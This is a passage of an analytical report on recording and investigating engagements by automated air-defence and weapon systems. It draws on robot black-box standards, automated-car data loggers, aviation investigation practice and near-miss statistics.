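Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot. They acknowledge that a robot which used the recorder to explain its own actions would break this rule. An air-defence crew could avoid the problem by replaying a copy of the recording on a separate computer.

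The table compares some of the draft's fields with an engagement log. The last column is a synthesis.

| Field in the draft | Status | Use in an engagement log |
|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot | Required | Would also need the officer who authorised this shot |
| Robot's clock, beside the recorder's clock | Required | Exposes a difference between the two |
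| Sensor readings and camera images | Optional | Would need their provenance |
| Decision code and reason | Optional | Would have to be required |
| Checksum for each record | Required | Detects accidental damage, but not a skilled forger |

Because the decision field is optional, a robot's sensor recording could meet the draft standard without containing a single decision. The checksum is non-cryptographic, so it gives none of the protection of a hash chain. The draft is a useful starting point for file structure, but it would need much stricter requirements before a court could rely on it.

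In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states record each weapon engagement and deposit a hash of the record with a treaty organisation, so that a state could later prove that a human had controlled the weapon. The proposal addresses an adversary's distrust, which flight recorders were not designed to do, but states have not adopted it.

### IEEE 7001 and recorders for automated cars

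IEEE 7001 is a published standard on how transparent an autonomous system should be. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*. It defines testable levels of transparency for five groups, including accident investigators and lawyers. Those groups need different things, so a system could score well for its users and badly for investigators. A defence ministry could use the levels in a contract, but would still have to specify the fields of an engagement log.

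IEEE SA, the standard's publisher, explains the need for it in *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* with the example of driverless cars, whose simple event recorders showed what had gone wrong but not why. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering association, sets a minimum list of data and a common format. It notes that without a human driver, the driving system may be the only source of evidence about a collision. The same problem arises with a launcher whose crew are several kilometres away.

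UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder in cars with automated lane keeping. The recorder stores changes of control, such as when the system switched on, when it signalled the driver to take over, or when the driver overrode it by steering. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, agreed that the recorder's main purposes are to monitor safety and to establish when the system was in control, though courts may also use the data to decide liability.

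The regulation's recorder is probably the best model for recording an air-defence system's firing mode. A short list of mode changes would have shown whether the launch at the Tornado was automatic, but not why the software classified the aircraft as a missile. There appears to be no formal proposal to use the recorder for weapons.

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) gave the British government technical advice on which data future automated vehicles should record for safety monitoring and incident investigation. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, later moved its recorder guidance into annexes of a new regulation on automated driving, with two items still to settle before its June 2026 session.

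Recent proposals for drones and AI agents are less exact. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in fields that include drones and power grids. It calls for tamper-evident logs, versioned policies, traceable use of software tools and a way for humans to override the agent. These would all help in air defence, but the survey does not specify a recorder. Temel's TRACE format for robots is more detailed. No public standard appears to define a decision recorder for armed drones.

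### Where the comparison with aviation is weakest

Civil aviation can publish a lesson without making the hazard worse, because a report on stalls doesn't change how aircraft stall. But an enemy may exploit a report on mistaken shootdowns, for example by sending drones through a corridor where it reveals that crews rarely fire. Forces can share the full lesson with cleared crews and publish a version without the exact criteria for firing, but outsiders then have to trust that the public version is fair.

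The "no blame" principle is also harder to defend for air-defence engagements. Most airline accidents are unintended, but a crew that shoots down an airliner normally meant to destroy its target, even if it misidentified the aircraft. The state may have a duty to investigate a possible crime, so it can't promise that nobody will face prosecution. Annex 13 already contains a similar limit, requiring investigators who suspect unlawful interference to inform the security authorities. A military safety team could promise confidentiality for statements, but not for recordings.

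The most serious difference between civil aviation and defence is how independent the investigators are. In American civil aviation, separate bodies operate aircraft, regulate them and investigate accidents. A defence ministry often does all three. Britain's Defence Safety Authority, for example, is separate from the operating commands but remains part of the ministry. In 1995, the US General Accounting Office found serious flaws in an Army inquiry into a friendly-fire death in the Gulf War. The inquiry had cleared the officers without trying to resolve conflicting claims about warning shots and return fire.

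Independent investigators cannot force quick change. In 2018 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, recommended cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound. The Federal Aviation Administration issued its rule more than seven years later, after Congress had required part of the change. But the board could publish its recommendation and keep listing cases in which recordings had been lost. A military investigator whose reports are secret would have less power to embarrass a ministry into acting.

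### Near misses and correctly withheld fire

Mistaken shootdowns are too rare to provide enough lessons by themselves. Suppose a force fires 30 times without a known mistake. Its true rate of mistakes could still be 9.5 per cent, because even at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 30 independent shots:

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the same force examines 3,000 harmless tracks and finds no false recommendation to fire, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent for the rate of false recommendations. This differs from the rate of mistaken firings because a crew can reject bad advice. Tracks from the same daily flights are also not fully independent. Examining harmless tracks still gives engineers a much better chance of finding a fault before anyone fires.

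The Black Hawk case supports this approach. Army helicopters had been flying in the no-fly zone with the wrong IFF code for almost two years. AWACS crews had seen the code, but nobody had told the helicopter pilots. A routine check of recorded replies would have found this recurring fault, even if it did not cause the missing reply.

Forces should review every case in which the system recommended fire and the crew held it, along with a random sample of routine engagements. Reviewers should find out what prevented the shot. If the crew held fire because a civil flight plan arrived, the force can make that source more reliable. If one operator happened to notice that the aircraft was climbing, another crew might miss it.

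Reviewers may be unable to tell whether holding fire was correct. An unidentified aircraft that turned away could have been a lost airliner or an enemy on reconnaissance. Reviewers can identify some of these aircraft from civil radar and allied records, and they should mark the rest as unknown. Counting every uneventful case as a success would teach crews that waiting is always safe.

Crews may already hold fire too long because they expect their decisions to be reviewed, and a programme that studied only incidents involving friendly aircraft would make this worse. The programme should also include real attacks that crews detected late or failed to engage, even though those records may be more sensitive.

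Near misses may also have different causes from fatal mistakes. A crew that easily rejects a recommendation on a quiet night may accept the same one during a missile attack. Analysts should compare cases with similar time pressure and equipment faults, and use simulators for conditions missing from the recordings. They should also be careful with reassuring totals. A hundred rejected false alarms could mean that crews are good at spotting them, but they also mean that the software has recommended destroying a harmless aircraft a hundred times.
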